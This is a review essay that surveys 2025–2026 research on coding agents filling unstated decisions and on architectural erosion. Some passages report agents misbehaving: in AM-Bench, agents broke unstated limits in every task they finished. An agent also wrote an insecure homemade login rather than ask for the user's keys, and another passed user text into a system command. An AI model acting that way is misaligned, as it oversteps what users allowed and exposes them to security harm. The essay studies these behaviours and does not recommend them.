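Sarkar's second study covered 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, reports that requests about architecture rose by 52% and those about the interface's appearance by 15%. Highly complex requests rose by 68% and simple ones by 22%. Developers first used better models to do more of the same work, then moved to harder tasks after four to six weeks.

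Messages about architecture rose by 52%, but messages per user rose by 44% overall. If Cursor measured both figures on the same basis, architecture's share of all messages grew by only about 6%, for example from 5% to 5.3%. Users may be asking the agent to choose a design or just to explain the existing one. Melas-Kyriazi suggests that larger, faster-growing codebases take more effort to understand and fit together, which would lead to more requests of both kinds.

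*More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) describes developers as moving from "downstream implementers toward upstream decision-makers". That fits Anthropic's averages, but Cursor's figures suggest that agents are also taking on more upstream work. People may therefore spend more of their time on architecture while making a smaller share of the decisions about it.

### What happens inside a session

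The best independent evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from 589 developers working on public projects. The developers had installed a tool that records their conversations with the agents and tracks whether the developer or the agent wrote each line of the saved code.

In 41% of sessions, agents wrote more than 99% of the saved code. Baumann and colleagues call this vibe coding. In 25%, people wrote all of the saved code and used the agent for help such as explanations. In the rest, both contributed code. The share of vibe coding sessions grew from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

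Many people in vibe coding sessions hadn't left the decisions to the agent, although the term usually suggests that they had. A model sorted users by how they behaved in each session, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a steady goal and makes precise corrections. This type was also the most common in vibe coding sessions, at 37%.

People often found out what the agent had chosen only after it had acted, and then overruled it, instead of planning first and leaving the agent to carry out the plan. In Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, well below the rate in Anthropic's own study of agent autonomy. People interrupted it in about 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of prompts they corrected it, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. These rates barely differed between vibe coding and other sessions.

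The pushback figure is approximate. When the model that produced it labelled messages as pushback or not, its labels matched human judgements in 79 of 100 test cases. The figure also includes messages such as "It still crashes", which report a fault without making a decision.

The data also include measures that don't depend on a model's reading of a conversation. Before saving their work, people deleted about 30% of the lines agents had written. Submitting a finished plan made up 0.1% of agents' actions but was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that people interrupted. Developers who saw a plan often changed direction before any code existed. Agents formally submitted only 2,966 plans, so at most about a quarter of the Claude Code sessions included one, though some people will have discussed a plan in ordinary conversation instead.

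Security flaws give some idea of which choices people miss. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic scanner over the code before and after each change and found that vibe-coded changes introduced 0.47 potential vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. In one case, an agent pasted a user's text straight into a system command, so anyone who controlled the text could run their own commands. A developer who noticed this would probably have objected. Still, the difference may partly reflect the kinds of projects people choose to vibe code, and two types of warning account for nearly half of the findings.

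The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the recording tool. Companies with private code may work differently. The data also miss some failures, because the tool saves nothing when a developer throws away all of the agent's work.

### When agents plan for other agents

Anthropic's two categories best fit a conversation between one person and one agent. But in 48% of the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, the main agent passed at least one task to another agent. The main agent writes the second agent's instructions, so it makes the planning decisions about what that agent should do, which approach it should take and when the task is finished.

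Some of this delegation is trivial, such as sending a second agent to find every file that mentions receipts. But the first agent can also divide a whole feature among several others and decide where each one's part ends. Those divisions may become boundaries in the finished program, which would make them architectural decisions, though the person might see them only as a list of jobs scrolling past.

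Long unsupervised runs are still unusual among ordinary users. The newsletter guide *Designing Loops* (2026) reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, published tips in June 2026 for running Anthropic's Opus model for hours or days without supervision. It stresses that Cherny was still writing prompts. In SWE-chat, by contrast, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes.

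Making 70% of the planning decisions soon becomes impractical for people who direct many agents. Suppose one person directs 20 agents, and each agent's work involves ten planning decisions a day. To make 70% of them, the person would have to make 140 decisions, or about one every three and a half minutes for eight hours, with no time left to read the results. If they made one decision per agent, their share would be 10%. Whether they still controlled the architecture would depend on which 20 decisions they made and whether they knew about the other 180.

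## How agents settle what they were not told

Agents use whatever guidance they can find to make the decisions that people leave to them. This happens even in a session with a single agent, because nearly every instruction, like the request for receipts, leaves some details unspecified.

Complete instructions are impractical, partly because even a small step contains several decisions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists those involved in adding outside code to a project: whether to use a library at all, which library, which version, whether something already in the project would do, and how to record the choice. Writing down the answers to all such questions would mean doing much of the programming.

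People also don't know all their requirements at the start. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 100 jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000, into tests for coding agents. They also studied conversations between clients and freelancers. Of the requirements that emerged after a client's first request, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

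Many gaps in instructions are harmless. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from well-specified tasks and ran agents on what was left. Some deletions made every attempt fail, some made the results vary, and some made no difference because the agents reliably inferred what was missing. The researchers used these results to sort the deletions because reading an instruction is a poor way to tell which gaps matter.

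### What fills the gaps

An agent can settle an open choice by following habits the model learned in training, the project's existing code, an instruction file or the tool's defaults, or by asking the user. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the influence of habits, existing code and written rules in 5,625 trials.

The researchers built a small Python web program for managing projects and tasks, then had agents add a feature that returns the details of one task. The request left some choices open, such as whether to send the task's identifier as a number (1) or as text ("1"), and the tests accepted either. When there was no similar code to copy, four agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI made the same choices in 359 of 360 runs, each time picking the most direct way to write the code.

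Existing code overrode these habits. When every similar file in the project did the opposite, the agents followed the files, again in 359 of 360 runs. The agents were instructed to follow the project's conventions, so the result partly measures obedience, but they had to work out what those conventions were from the code.

The location of the code mattered more than the amount. When the three files that handled tasks used one style and the three that handled projects used another, agents adding a task feature copied the task files 96% of the time. In one test, two of the three task files sent identifiers as text, and GPT-6 Sol copied them in all 15 runs or in none, depending on which two they were. So if a developer improves how the web shop's customer pages handle errors, an agent working on the order pages may well keep copying the old way.

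Code rarely records why someone wrote it as they did, so an agent can't easily tell a deliberate rule from a shortcut taken before a deadline. The problem grows as changes accumulate, because each copy of the shortcut makes it look more like a rule.

Zhu and colleagues found that written rules were the most reliable way to get agents to depart from existing code. When all the existing code went against the desired choice, agents made that choice in none of 60 runs without guidance, 38 of 60 with a code example, and 59 of 60 with a sentence that stated the choice and said it took priority over existing code. In a separate test, the same kind of rule worked in all 60 runs when it was in the instruction file. However, a rule helps only if somebody foresaw the choice, and the tests covered one rule at a time on a short task, while real instruction files often contain dozens.

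Habits from training can also go out of date. *YUL* (2026) describes a tool that checks the library versions an agent adds to a project, blocks outdated ones and reports the latest release. Without the tool, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and another agent using a DeepSeek model sometimes chose outdated versions, which may contain known security flaws. With it, the agents ended on the latest version in 39 of 42 affected Opus runs and 52 of 54 affected DeepSeek runs.

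### Is an agent a higher-level compiler?

A common argument for leaving these choices to agents is that programmers have handed over choices before. In the early 1950s, most programmers wrote machine instructions by hand and decided where to store each number. IBM's FORTRAN, released in 1957, let them write formulas, which a compiler turned into machine instructions. Programmers gave up thousands of small choices and, over time, mostly stopped reading the compiler's output. On this view, an agent is a compiler for English, and most people will soon have as little reason to read its code as they now have to read machine code.

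Unlike a compiler, an agent chooses part of what the program does. A FORTRAN program already determines the result. If it multiplies a price by a quantity, the compiler can use many sequences of instructions, but every correct one gives the same total. An agent told to "email customers a receipt when they buy something" could write many programs that behave differently, including one that emails customers who check out as guests and one that skips them.

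Real compilers sometimes fill gaps in a program in ways that change the result. FORTRAN's programmers didn't have to declare whether a variable held whole numbers or fractions. If its name began with a letter from I to N, the compiler treated it as a whole number, so a programmer who stored 2.50 in a variable called MONEY got 2. But the rule was in the manual and always worked the same way.

In Zhu and colleagues' trials, agents were almost perfectly consistent when there was nothing to copy, even though an agent can give a different answer each time. They were still hard to predict, because no manual lists their habits and moving an example from one file to another could reverse the outcome.

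The comparison would be fairer if agents received complete requirements. Li and colleagues gave complete requirements to two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 Flash, whose software passed every test in 75% and 71% of jobs. A compiler that mistranslated a quarter of programs would be unusable, but neither model was among the strongest in the study, and better models should make fewer of these mistakes. Better models will probably guess people's wishes more accurately too, but the shop owner's sentence still doesn't contain the answer about guests.

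### How the tool and the prompt shape the system

The gaps that agents fill include architectural decisions. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Without Architects*, surveyed six coding tools and identified five mechanisms by which this happens:

- Model selection: different models write differently structured code, so switching models in a menu can change the design.
- Task decomposition: as noted earlier, an agent that divides a job among others may also be dividing up the program.
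- Default configuration: unless the developer sets rules, the model's training habits decide.
- Scaffolding and autonomous generation: a template, or an agent building a whole project from one prompt, picks the framework, database, login system and hosting all at once.
- Integration protocols: the tool's way of connecting to outside services carries over into the program. One such way is the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools and data.

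The survey gives reasons to think each mechanism exists but doesn't measure how often any of them changes a system. Defaults are the easiest to see. Bolt.new, Lovable and v0, which generate apps from a description, all default to React, TypeScript and Tailwind. Someone who asks one of them for "a todo app with auth" gets all three without having chosen them.

Konrad and colleagues also used Claude Code to build a customer-service chatbot from three different prompts:

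| What the prompt asked for | Lines of code | Files | Main components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to product questions from a list of FAQs | 141 | 2 | FAQ loader, chat handler |
| Replies in a fixed data format, with validation | 472 | 4 | Format checker, retry handler, fallback replies |
| An agent that can search a knowledge base, look up accounts and pass customers to a person | 827 | 6 | Tool registry, agent loop, SQLite database |

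They conclude that wording alone produced different systems for the same task, but they acknowledge that the prompts contained different architectural expectations. A chatbot that looks up customers' accounts does more than one that answers from a list, so it naturally needs more code. They also ran each prompt only once, with one agent, so chance could explain some of the difference. A better test of what agents decide by themselves would run one vague prompt many times and compare the results.

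The programs include parts that the prompts, as the paper summarises them, didn't request. All three use the web framework Express, though none of the summaries mentions a framework. Asking for validated replies led to a fallback, which determines what customers see when the model can't produce a valid reply. Asking for account lookups led to a database, which someone will have to secure and back up. These additions are reasonable, but a developer who saw only a working chatbot might not know about them.

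### What agents choose when nobody names a tool

Amplifying, a research company, has run larger tests of unprompted choices. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (February 2026), Ong and Vikati gave Claude Code requests such as "add feature flags" (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) in four new projects, without naming any tool. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July, repeated the requests with newer models. Each model answered 810 times, across 20 categories of tool.

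Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of using an existing product in 11% of its choices, compared with 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 20.5% for Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month as Fable 5's. The two newer models agreed 95% of the time on whether to build or use a product, but only 80% of the time on the exact choice. This is some evidence that changing the model changes the design.

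One example of such a difference comes from a request to "add caching" to a Python project. A cache keeps copies of recent results so that the program doesn't have to recompute them. Sonnet 4.5 proposed Redis, a separate program that stores data in memory and can serve several copies of an application at once. Fable 5 wrote a small cache inside the application, explaining that this suited a program running as a single process and that the developer could swap in Redis later.

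Fable 5's answer is arguably better for a small project, since the team has one less program to run. But it relies on the application continuing to run as a single copy. If the web shop gets busy and the team starts a second copy, each will have its own cache. When the owner raises a price from €40 to €45, one copy may still show the old price, so a customer who refreshes the page could see the price switch between €40 and €45.

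The models also chose how long to keep old results, with Sonnet 4.5 choosing five minutes and Fable 5 a default of 30 seconds. For a shop, this determines how long customers may see an outdated price, so the owner may well have a preference.

Sometimes the agent chose whatever it could finish alone. In one project, it wrote its own login system because Supabase, a hosted service, required an account and keys that only the user could create. That login ran in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could tamper with it, so it would protect private data poorly. Amplifying advises developers to review homemade logins but considers homemade caches fine.

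Amplifying sells private versions of these tests to companies that make developer tools, so it benefits if those companies believe that agents' choices determine their sales. It has also described the same data in opposite ways. In February, Ong and Vikati announced that Claude Code "builds, not buys", though only 12% of choices were custom code. The July report describes the February data as showing a model that buys. The figures are more useful than the headlines, and they vary by category. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, custom caches rose from 0% to 57% of caching choices, while custom email code rose only from 32% to 34%.

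In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested eight models and found evidence that they have strong preferences. For projects that needed high performance, where languages such as Rust or C++ usually fit better, the models still used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. NumPy, a popular numerical library, appeared in answers to 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solutions didn't use it. The models' stated recommendations were also a weak guide to what they then used.

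These models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and Twist and colleagues tested them without a harness or an existing codebase. The models favored popular libraries, which is almost the opposite of Fable 5's tendency to write its own code. A developer who has learned one model's habits may therefore have to learn new ones after an upgrade. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) proposes a controlled experiment to test whether instruction files can reliably override such habits, and whether agents tell users about the libraries they add.

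### How often agents ask, and what they gain

Agents could avoid many wrong guesses by asking, but they usually don't. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions, and removed or blurred the goal, the context, or the limits on what the agent was free to do. They ran the same five models in each of four harnesses, the software around the model. In three harnesses, agents asked for information or permission in 8.5–10.7% of the underspecified runs. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%, so how often an agent asks depends heavily on the harness.

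Models also differ in how often they ask questions, at least when they have a dedicated tool for asking. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts at programming tasks with missing details, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

The gains from asking can be large:

| Test | Success without answers | Success with answers | Success with complete instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
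| *SWE-Clar*, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| *SWE-Clar*, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% |
| *AM-Bench*, goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% (estimate) | 76.5% |

The agents in *SWE-Clar* were told to ask about anything unclear, and another model played the client. They scored very low without answers, partly because the tests run each program in a fixed way, which the agents often could learn only by asking the client. A program could do everything the client wanted and still fail because it expected its input in a different form.

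Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from bug reports in open-source projects and trained a small model to ask questions, rewarding it for questions that were relevant and that a user could answer. Most people can copy out an error message, for example, but few can say in what order a program's internal components run. The model asked an average of three questions per report and succeeded slightly more often than GPT-5, which asked about five. Without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, hardly better than when it asked nothing.

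The *AM-Bench* figure is an estimate because nobody answered the agents' questions. When an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete task. This assumes that the user would have supplied everything missing, so the estimate is probably optimistic.

Even on that assumption, asking questions helped little when the instructions left out what was off-limits. Agents finished 77.5% of these tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but broke an unstated limit in every task they finished. Questions would have raised the success rate only from 0% to 3.2%. The 0% is partly due to the study's design, since the tasks put forbidden tools within reach and an agent can hardly obey a rule it has never seen. Still, a missing limit doesn't stop an agent from working, as a missing goal can, so nothing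 prompts it to ask a question.

Vague words cause a similar problem. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) made short programming problems ambiguous and had GPT-4o attempt them without asking for clarification. It solved 8.9% of them, compared with 89% of the clear versions, and did worst when a vague term such as "clean up" replaced a precise one. Pu and colleagues found that agents confidently made wrong assumptions about phrases like "the file", but sometimes noticed when the detail was deleted altogether.

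Researchers have tried to find gaps in requests automatically. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that models left to decide for themselves often fail to ask necessary questions. An older method, ClarifyGPT, generates several programs from one request and asks about the points where they behave differently, but it asks many unnecessary questions. It would also have trouble detecting the consistent habits that Zhu and colleagues found, because programs that all make the same assumption would not differ on that point.

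### Interruption or rework

Pu and colleagues name three drawbacks to an agent asking questions: the user has to switch tasks, the work waits for an answer, and too many questions wear down the user's trust. Guessing avoids these problems, but someone may have to redo the work if the guess is wrong.

Suppose a question takes ten minutes of a developer's time, including the time to get back to what they were doing, and the agent's guess has a 20% chance of being wrong. Asking is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would take more than 50 minutes to fix, because 0.20 × 50 = 10. By this measure, an agent should guess how to format a price such as €40 and ask what happens to old orders when a customer deletes an account.

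Grouping questions lowers the threshold for asking. If five questions in one message take 15 minutes, each takes three minutes, and asking is worthwhile for any mistake that would take more than 15 minutes to fix. *ClarEval* told eleven agents to clarify before coding and found that they differed in how well they grouped questions. GPT-5-Coder tended to ask about several missing details at once, and the details it recovered took an average of 1.5 rounds of conversation. Qwen2.5-Coder often asked about them one at a time and took an average of 2.4 rounds.

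Telling an agent how busy the user is also changes how often it asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions, or that the user was busy and the agent should interrupt them only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. Asking questions raised its average score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 asked of the busy user. Whether they were worth asking depends on how valuable the user's time is.

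Coding agents have made rework faster, which is a good reason for them to ask fewer questions. If an agent can rebuild a page in two minutes, many people would rather see a wrong version and correct it than answer questions about a page that doesn't exist yet. Developers in the public Claude Code sessions described earlier seem to have worked this way, since they corrected the agent far more often than it asked them anything.

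This works for choices that people can see. An owner will notice a badly laid-out receipt but probably won't notice that guests never receive one, and nobody can redo work they don't know is wrong. Agents can help by guessing and then stating the assumption. A line in the agent's final report such as "guests without an email address get no receipt" interrupts nobody and takes seconds to read, but an agent can write it only if it recognised that there was a choice. In Amplifying's tests, Fable 5 added notes to about a third of its custom code naming a product that could replace it, and it named Redis for all 16 of its homemade caches. Some tools go further and raise such choices before the work starts.

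## How small choices add up to a system's structure

One response to all this guessing is for people to make the large decisions and leave the small ones to agents, much as Fred Brooks wanted a few architects to design a system and many implementers to build it. This isn't enough if the agents' decisions don't reliably follow the design. A system's real structure is in its code, whatever the diagrams show, and agents now make most of the decisions about code, so the structure can depart from the design without anyone changing the design.

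### Eleven screens

Suppose the web shop's developers decide that only one part of the program, the order service, may read the order tables in the database. Every screen that shows orders then has to get them from the order service. That keeps rules about orders, such as leaving out cancelled ones, in one place.

The owner then asks for a screen that lists today's orders for the warehouse. The order service has no function for this, so an agent writes a five-line database query in the screen's own code, with a condition that leaves out cancelled orders. The screen works and the tests pass. Over the next few months, agents add ten more screens, for returns, the accountant and so on, and copy the query for each from an earlier screen.

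The screens now depend more on the details of the database, or are more tightly coupled to it. If a developer splits the column for customers' names in two, twelve pieces of code may need to change instead of one. The shop also has twelve copies of the rule about cancelled orders. Suppose it adds an "on hold" status, and the rule should leave out those orders too. If a developer has a 2% chance of overlooking any one copy, the chance of overlooking at least one is 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%. The warehouse might then pack orders that the accountant's screen leaves out.

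Architectural erosion is this kind of growing gap between the intended architecture and the actual one. A 1992 paper by Perry and Wolf used "erosion" for breaking an architectural principle and "drift" for insensitivity to it, though many writers now use them interchangeably. Thoughtworks' *Architecture drift reduction with LLMs* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which agents and people copy the patterns they find, including bad ones. The earlier finding that agents copy the most closely related files suggests how this could happen in the shop.

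Some architectural decisions hold without further attention. If the shop's only database is in Frankfurt, a new screen can't move it to another country. If the screens' code has no database password, it can't read the tables directly. The argument applies to Eden and Kazman's non-local rules, which every later change also has to follow.

### Do agents follow rules about structure?

Shuvo, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Context Before Code*, describe a failure much like the shop's. Their small team used a language model to build a platform where organisations keep documents in separate projects, so every database query needed a filter limiting it to the right project. Early versions of the generated code left out this filter, which could have exposed one project's data to another, and the developers had to add it. They report that the generated code usually omitted such rules unless the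 prompt stated them. The paper is a retrospective account of two systems, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

Stating structural rules can make the work harder for agents. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the server side of a blogging site from scratch. The task had 80 versions, all of which required the same 19 operations. The simplest versions named only a web framework, while others added up to three structural requirements: a layered architecture, a particular database and a particular library for accessing it. Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half of the checks on the simplest versions. When all three requirements were added, their pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points.

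Those checks tested whether the site worked, so the fall doesn't show how many structural rules the models broke. Not every requirement lowered every model's score. With the same simple harness, GPT-5.2 scored about 29 points lower when only the layered architecture was added, while MiniMax-M2.5 scored 4 points higher, though each figure comes from only 12 runs. Many of the failures came from faulty database queries and misuse of the access library.

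Working software may still break the design. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) takes design rules from developers' discussions and checks whether agents' fixes break any rule that applies. Passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether a fix followed the design. In the shop, for example, a test that compares the warehouse list with the expected orders would pass wherever the query was in the code.

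### When agents build on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents repeatedly extend their own programs. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, more advanced kinds of search, and finally support for Go, Rust and Java. At each step it sees the new requirements and the existing code, but not the earlier conversation or later requirements. If it designed the first version only for Python, it has to work around that choice or undo it.

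The researchers measured "structural erosion", by which they mean the concentration of complexity in a few functions. A function's cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through it, which rises by about one with each "if" or loop. Multiplying this by the square root of the number of lines gives the function's "mass". Erosion is then:

*mass of functions with complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions*

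For example, a 100-line function with complexity 20 has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200. Five 25-line functions with complexity 4 have a mass of 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 100 together. A program with only these six functions has an erosion of 200 ÷ 300 = 0.67.

Erosion rose in 77% of runs, and verbosity, the share of lines that were duplicated or matched known patterns of wasteful code, rose in 75.5%. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the same function until it had grown from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity had risen from 13 to 92. Seven command-line options each had a near-identical pair of branches, where a shared helper function would have been enough.

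Telling agents to avoid oversized functions and needless code improved their programs from the start. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of steps at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still got worse from step to step, although GPT-5.4's improved.

It is less clear how much this kind of erosion matters. Across the benchmark, erosion had almost no correlation with whether the next step passed its tests (−0.02) and only a weak one with that step's cost (0.17). Program length predicted cost better (0.50).

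Sagenschneider (2026), in *Conserved amount, negotiable placement*, tested whether the architecture can limit such changes. Claude Opus 4.8 made the same 60 changes to two versions of a pet clinic program. In the version using Spring, a common Java framework, a new rule typically adds a few lines to an existing function. In the version using OfficeFloor, each rule is a separate function that developers connect to the others. Claude worked under five conditions: no extra guidance, a request for well-structured code, an automatic quality check, a formula for scoring the structure, or a second agent that reviewed each change. Ten runs of each combination produced 6,000 changes.

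The finished programs contained similar amounts of complexity, differing by 7–20% depending on the measure. But in the Spring version, where that complexity ended up depended heavily on the instructions. Without guidance, 34% of the accumulated change was in a single file, compared with 12% when the agent had the formula. In the OfficeFloor version, the figure was 11% without guidance, and neither the written instructions nor the automatic check changed it much. Only the AI reviewer clearly changed it, raising it to 15% by bringing related rules together. This suggests that an architecture can settle some small choices in advance by leaving the agent fewer places to put new code.

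Sagenschneider is affiliated with OfficeFloor, and the experiment used only one program for each framework. Spring also did better on some measures. Changes to the Spring version cost $0.15 less and took 48 seconds less on average, and a fresh agent asked to identify the business rules found slightly more of them in that version. Sixty changes may be too few for a more even structure to help, or the structure may matter less than engineers assume.

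Agents broke earlier work in both architectures. In the last twelve changes, at least 98% of new rules worked when tested alone. But without guidance, all the rules added so far worked after only 27% of changes in the Spring version and 33% in the OfficeFloor version. With the AI reviewer, which looked for good structure, these figures were 3% and 13%. The averages are rough, because most runs did either very badly or fairly well, but the reviewer clearly didn't prevent the damage.

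### What happened in real projects

Two studies compared projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that didn't. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares how each group changed over the same months, to avoid mistaking general trends for effects of the agents.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 that didn't. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from a tool that scans code for possible faults rose by 30%, and the code's total complexity rose by 42%. Both stayed higher. The share of duplicated lines didn't change significantly.

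Much of the rise in warnings and complexity came from having more code. A further analysis that accounted for changes in code size and development speed found no separate effect of Cursor on warnings, but a rise of about 9% in complexity. It also found that complexity slows later work, but would have to roughly triple to cancel out Cursor's speed gain. He and colleagues therefore suspect that some developers also got frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

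Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption*, looked at the connections between parts of a program instead. They followed 74 Java projects that had adopted agents and 77 that hadn't, from six months before adoption to six months after. In each project they counted four "architectural smells", patterns that often indicate erosion:

- parts that depend on each other in a loop
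- parts that depend on less stable parts
- hubs with many connections in both directions
- oversized parts with too many responsibilities.

Adopters' code grew by 12.8% relative to the other projects, but the number of smells rose by only 1.1%, which could easily be chance. Smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%. Larsen and Moghaddam warn against calling the drop an improvement, because it came from adding code rather than removing smells.

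The study detected no change in the number of smells, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 11%, so smells could have grown almost as fast as the code. The analysis tool also failed on some projects, mainly the largest, where erosion may matter most.

### Why the findings differ

These studies measure different things, and most of their measures would probably miss the shop's eleven screens:

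| Study | Measure | Would it detect the eleven screens? |
|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | Complexity concentrated in a few functions | No, because the queries are short and simple |
| Orlanski and colleagues | Duplicated or wasteful lines | Probably, because the queries are copies |
| He and colleagues | Total complexity of the code | Barely, because a query adds few branches |
| He and colleagues | Longer duplicated passages | Perhaps not, because five lines may be too short to count |
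| Larsen and Moghaddam | Four patterns of dependency | Probably not, because the screens and the database don't form a loop |
| Sagenschneider | Concentration of complexity and changes in files | No, because the queries are spread over eleven files |

To detect this erosion directly, researchers need to compare the code with its intended design, but few open-source projects record that design in a form a program can check. Counting code smells doesn't measure erosion directly, because a project can break its own design rules without adding any smells, and a smell such as a huge function may not break those rules.

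The two studies of real projects don't necessarily contradict each other. Larsen and Moghaddam suggest that agents may write more complicated code inside each part of a program while respecting the boundaries between parts. Nobody has tested this explanation, but earlier research found that about a third of the types of code scanner warnings never occur alongside an architectural smell.

The projects also differed in age. Half of those that adopted Cursor were less than about a year and a half old, whereas the Java projects averaged more than six years. An established project gives agents more good examples to copy. Sagenschneider also calculated SlopCodeBench's measure of erosion for the unguided pet clinic programs and found averages of 0.09 and 0.13, compared with 0.68 for the programs that agents wrote from scratch in SlopCodeBench. The existing clinic code probably explains part of this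 gap, because it gave agents an example to follow and its many simple functions lower the score. But the tasks, languages and models also differed.

Six months may also be too short to see the effect on architecture. The Java adopters' smell density was still falling at the end of the study, mainly because their code was still growing faster, and the number of smells could catch up later. In the shop, for example, the first direct query does no harm until someone changes the table.

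Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. In SlopCodeBench, average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT-5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Opus 4.7. *AI-Generated Smells* (Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby, 2026) found that more capable models tended to write more bloated and tightly coupled code. Developers now have newer models than these, so the direction of change matters more than the exact scores, and so far that direction differs between companies.

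### Erosion in code written by people

People's code erodes too. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects and found an average erosion of 0.34, half that of the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the projects, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but the steps aren't equivalent, because an agent's step was a whole new feature, while the human figures came from up to 30 randomly chosen points in each project's history.

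The agents also worked under unusual conditions. They had no reviewer, and in the main test they were told only to meet the requirements. When GPT-5.5 was told to avoid bad habits, its average was 0.21, lower than that of the human projects. So the main results show what agents do when nobody asks for good structure, which is common enough in practice, but they don't show the limit of what agents can do.

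There is little direct evidence on broken rules. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) found that 18% of the dependency rules in projects' instruction files were already broken when someone wrote them down, usually by older code. Agent-assisted changes broke rules slightly more often than other changes (0.29% against 0.16%), but the difference could be due to chance.

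Agents could speed up erosion even if they were as careful as people. Suppose one change in 500 breaks a structural rule. A team that makes 1,000 changes a year will break two rules, but if agents let it make 5,000, it will break ten.

People can't keep control of an architecture just by making the large decisions, because agents don't reliably follow rules that no test enforces. Nobody has shown that agents break these rules more often per change than people do, but the rules need continuing attention through review, instruction files or automated checks.

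Agents could also make erosion easier to repair. Once someone notices the eleven queries, an agent could probably move them into the order service within an hour. But by then the copies may have diverged. If the warehouse screen includes orders on hold and the accountant's doesn't, someone at the shop has to decide which is right.

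## Which judgements stay with people, and why

An agent could have decided for itself whether the warehouse's list should include orders on hold. Many software architects think people should keep making at least some choices like this. In July 2026, a group of 22 met for 90 minutes to discuss which ones at EuroPLoP, a European conference on software design patterns. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports that the group strongly agreed people should make the architectural decisions, answer for the results, and write the rules that developers and agents both follow.

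The group was happy to leave much of the preparation to AI, such as listing options and comparing their drawbacks. One participant's team has a document of rules that no agent may edit. But the division was less clear in practice than the group's agreement suggests. Another participant described asking Claude for advice about moving a component into its own service. Claude agreed that it should move, and made the change within a few messages.

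The session is better evidence of what thoughtful practitioners believe than of whether they are right. Of the 18 participants who filled in a questionnaire, twelve were academics, and half used AI tools weekly or less often. The organisers also planned part of the discussion around tasks that "remain fundamentally human", which assumes that such tasks exist. Architects may also be biased when they judge systems that could replace them. In *Bridging Requirements and Architecture* (2026), practitioners who assessed an AI system for drafting architectures wanted people to check its work, but also said that architects often prefer their own solutions to a model's.

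Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026) gives a shorter list. Fiona Fung, the director of engineering for Claude Code, explains that Claude handles style, catches bugs and adds tests, while people review changes that need their expertise. Fung wants lawyers to advise on how much legal risk to accept, specialists to review security-sensitive code, and product managers and designers to judge whether a feature is good. Architecture isn't a separate item on this list, although Anthropic's staff had told the company a year earlier that they kept high-level design for themselves. Fung expects the list to change as models improve, whereas the EuroPLoP group described its list as fundamental.

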